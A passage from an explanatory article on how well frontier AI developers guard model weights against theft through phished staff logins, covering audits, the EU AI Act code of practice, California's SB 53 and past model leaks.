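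Anthropic's objection is partly fair, since an outsider can't see whether a second approval is really necessary. But Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about state attackers in its own August report. The dispute matters less for ordinary phishing. A system fully at level 3 should stop a well-funded criminal group that starts from a stolen login, and even level 2 requires hardware keys. A state can do more with the same login, because it may have an unknown software flaw ready for each later step.

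OpenAI and Anthropic both hold SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, which many business customers demand. For these, an independent accountant or certification body checks that a company follows the security controls it has committed to, such as rules on who approves new accounts and how quickly former staff lose access. These audits are not public tests of whether someone with a phished login could reach the weights. No frontier developer has published the full results of such a test, and detailed results would also help attackers. A developer could still publish the outside tester's name, where the test started and how far the tester got.

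### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The Act doesn't define "adequate". Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

Companies that sign the code must protect their models from insiders and from outside attackers who don't work for a state. For staff logins, the code lists multi-factor login, strong passwords, a ban on shared accounts, and email filters against suspicious links and other phishing attempts. Only people and software that need the weights should have access to them, and companies should review who has access at least every six months. They should also consider limiting outgoing data.

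However, the code calls for multi-factor login without requiring a phishing-resistant kind, so a password with a typed passcode would be enough. A signatory may also choose other measures if they achieve the same goal. The code is therefore weaker on this point than RAND's level 2 and NIST's rules for US federal agencies' own staff.

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law mentions neither phishing nor logins and sets no minimum standard, but developers must follow the framework they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law therefore holds a company to a safeguard such as two-person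 approval only if its framework promises it.

The reporting duties differ even more. Signatories of the EU code must tell the European AI Office about a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to weights, even copying an entire model, counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Neither the code nor SB 53 requires developers to tell the public about each theft.

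### Whether anyone has stolen weights this way

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported that a thief obtained a frontier developer's weights through a phished login. The December reports about OpenAI and Anthropic concern weak defences, not a theft.

Two well-known models leaked earlier, and RAND counts one as a clear case of losing a leading model and the other as an arguable case. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases people who had received the weights legitimately leaked them, so a better login page would not have prevented either leak.

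In April 2026 unauthorised users gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to a small group of large companies (Miller, 2026, *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*). This kind of access lets people use a model until Anthropic shuts the account, but Anthropic could never disable a stolen copy of the weights.

The lack of known thefts is only modest evidence that none has happened. The experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such intruders often stay undetected for years. If a theft in the past two years would have had a 30 percent chance of becoming known by now, the lack of known thefts should reduce the odds that one took place by only 30 percent.
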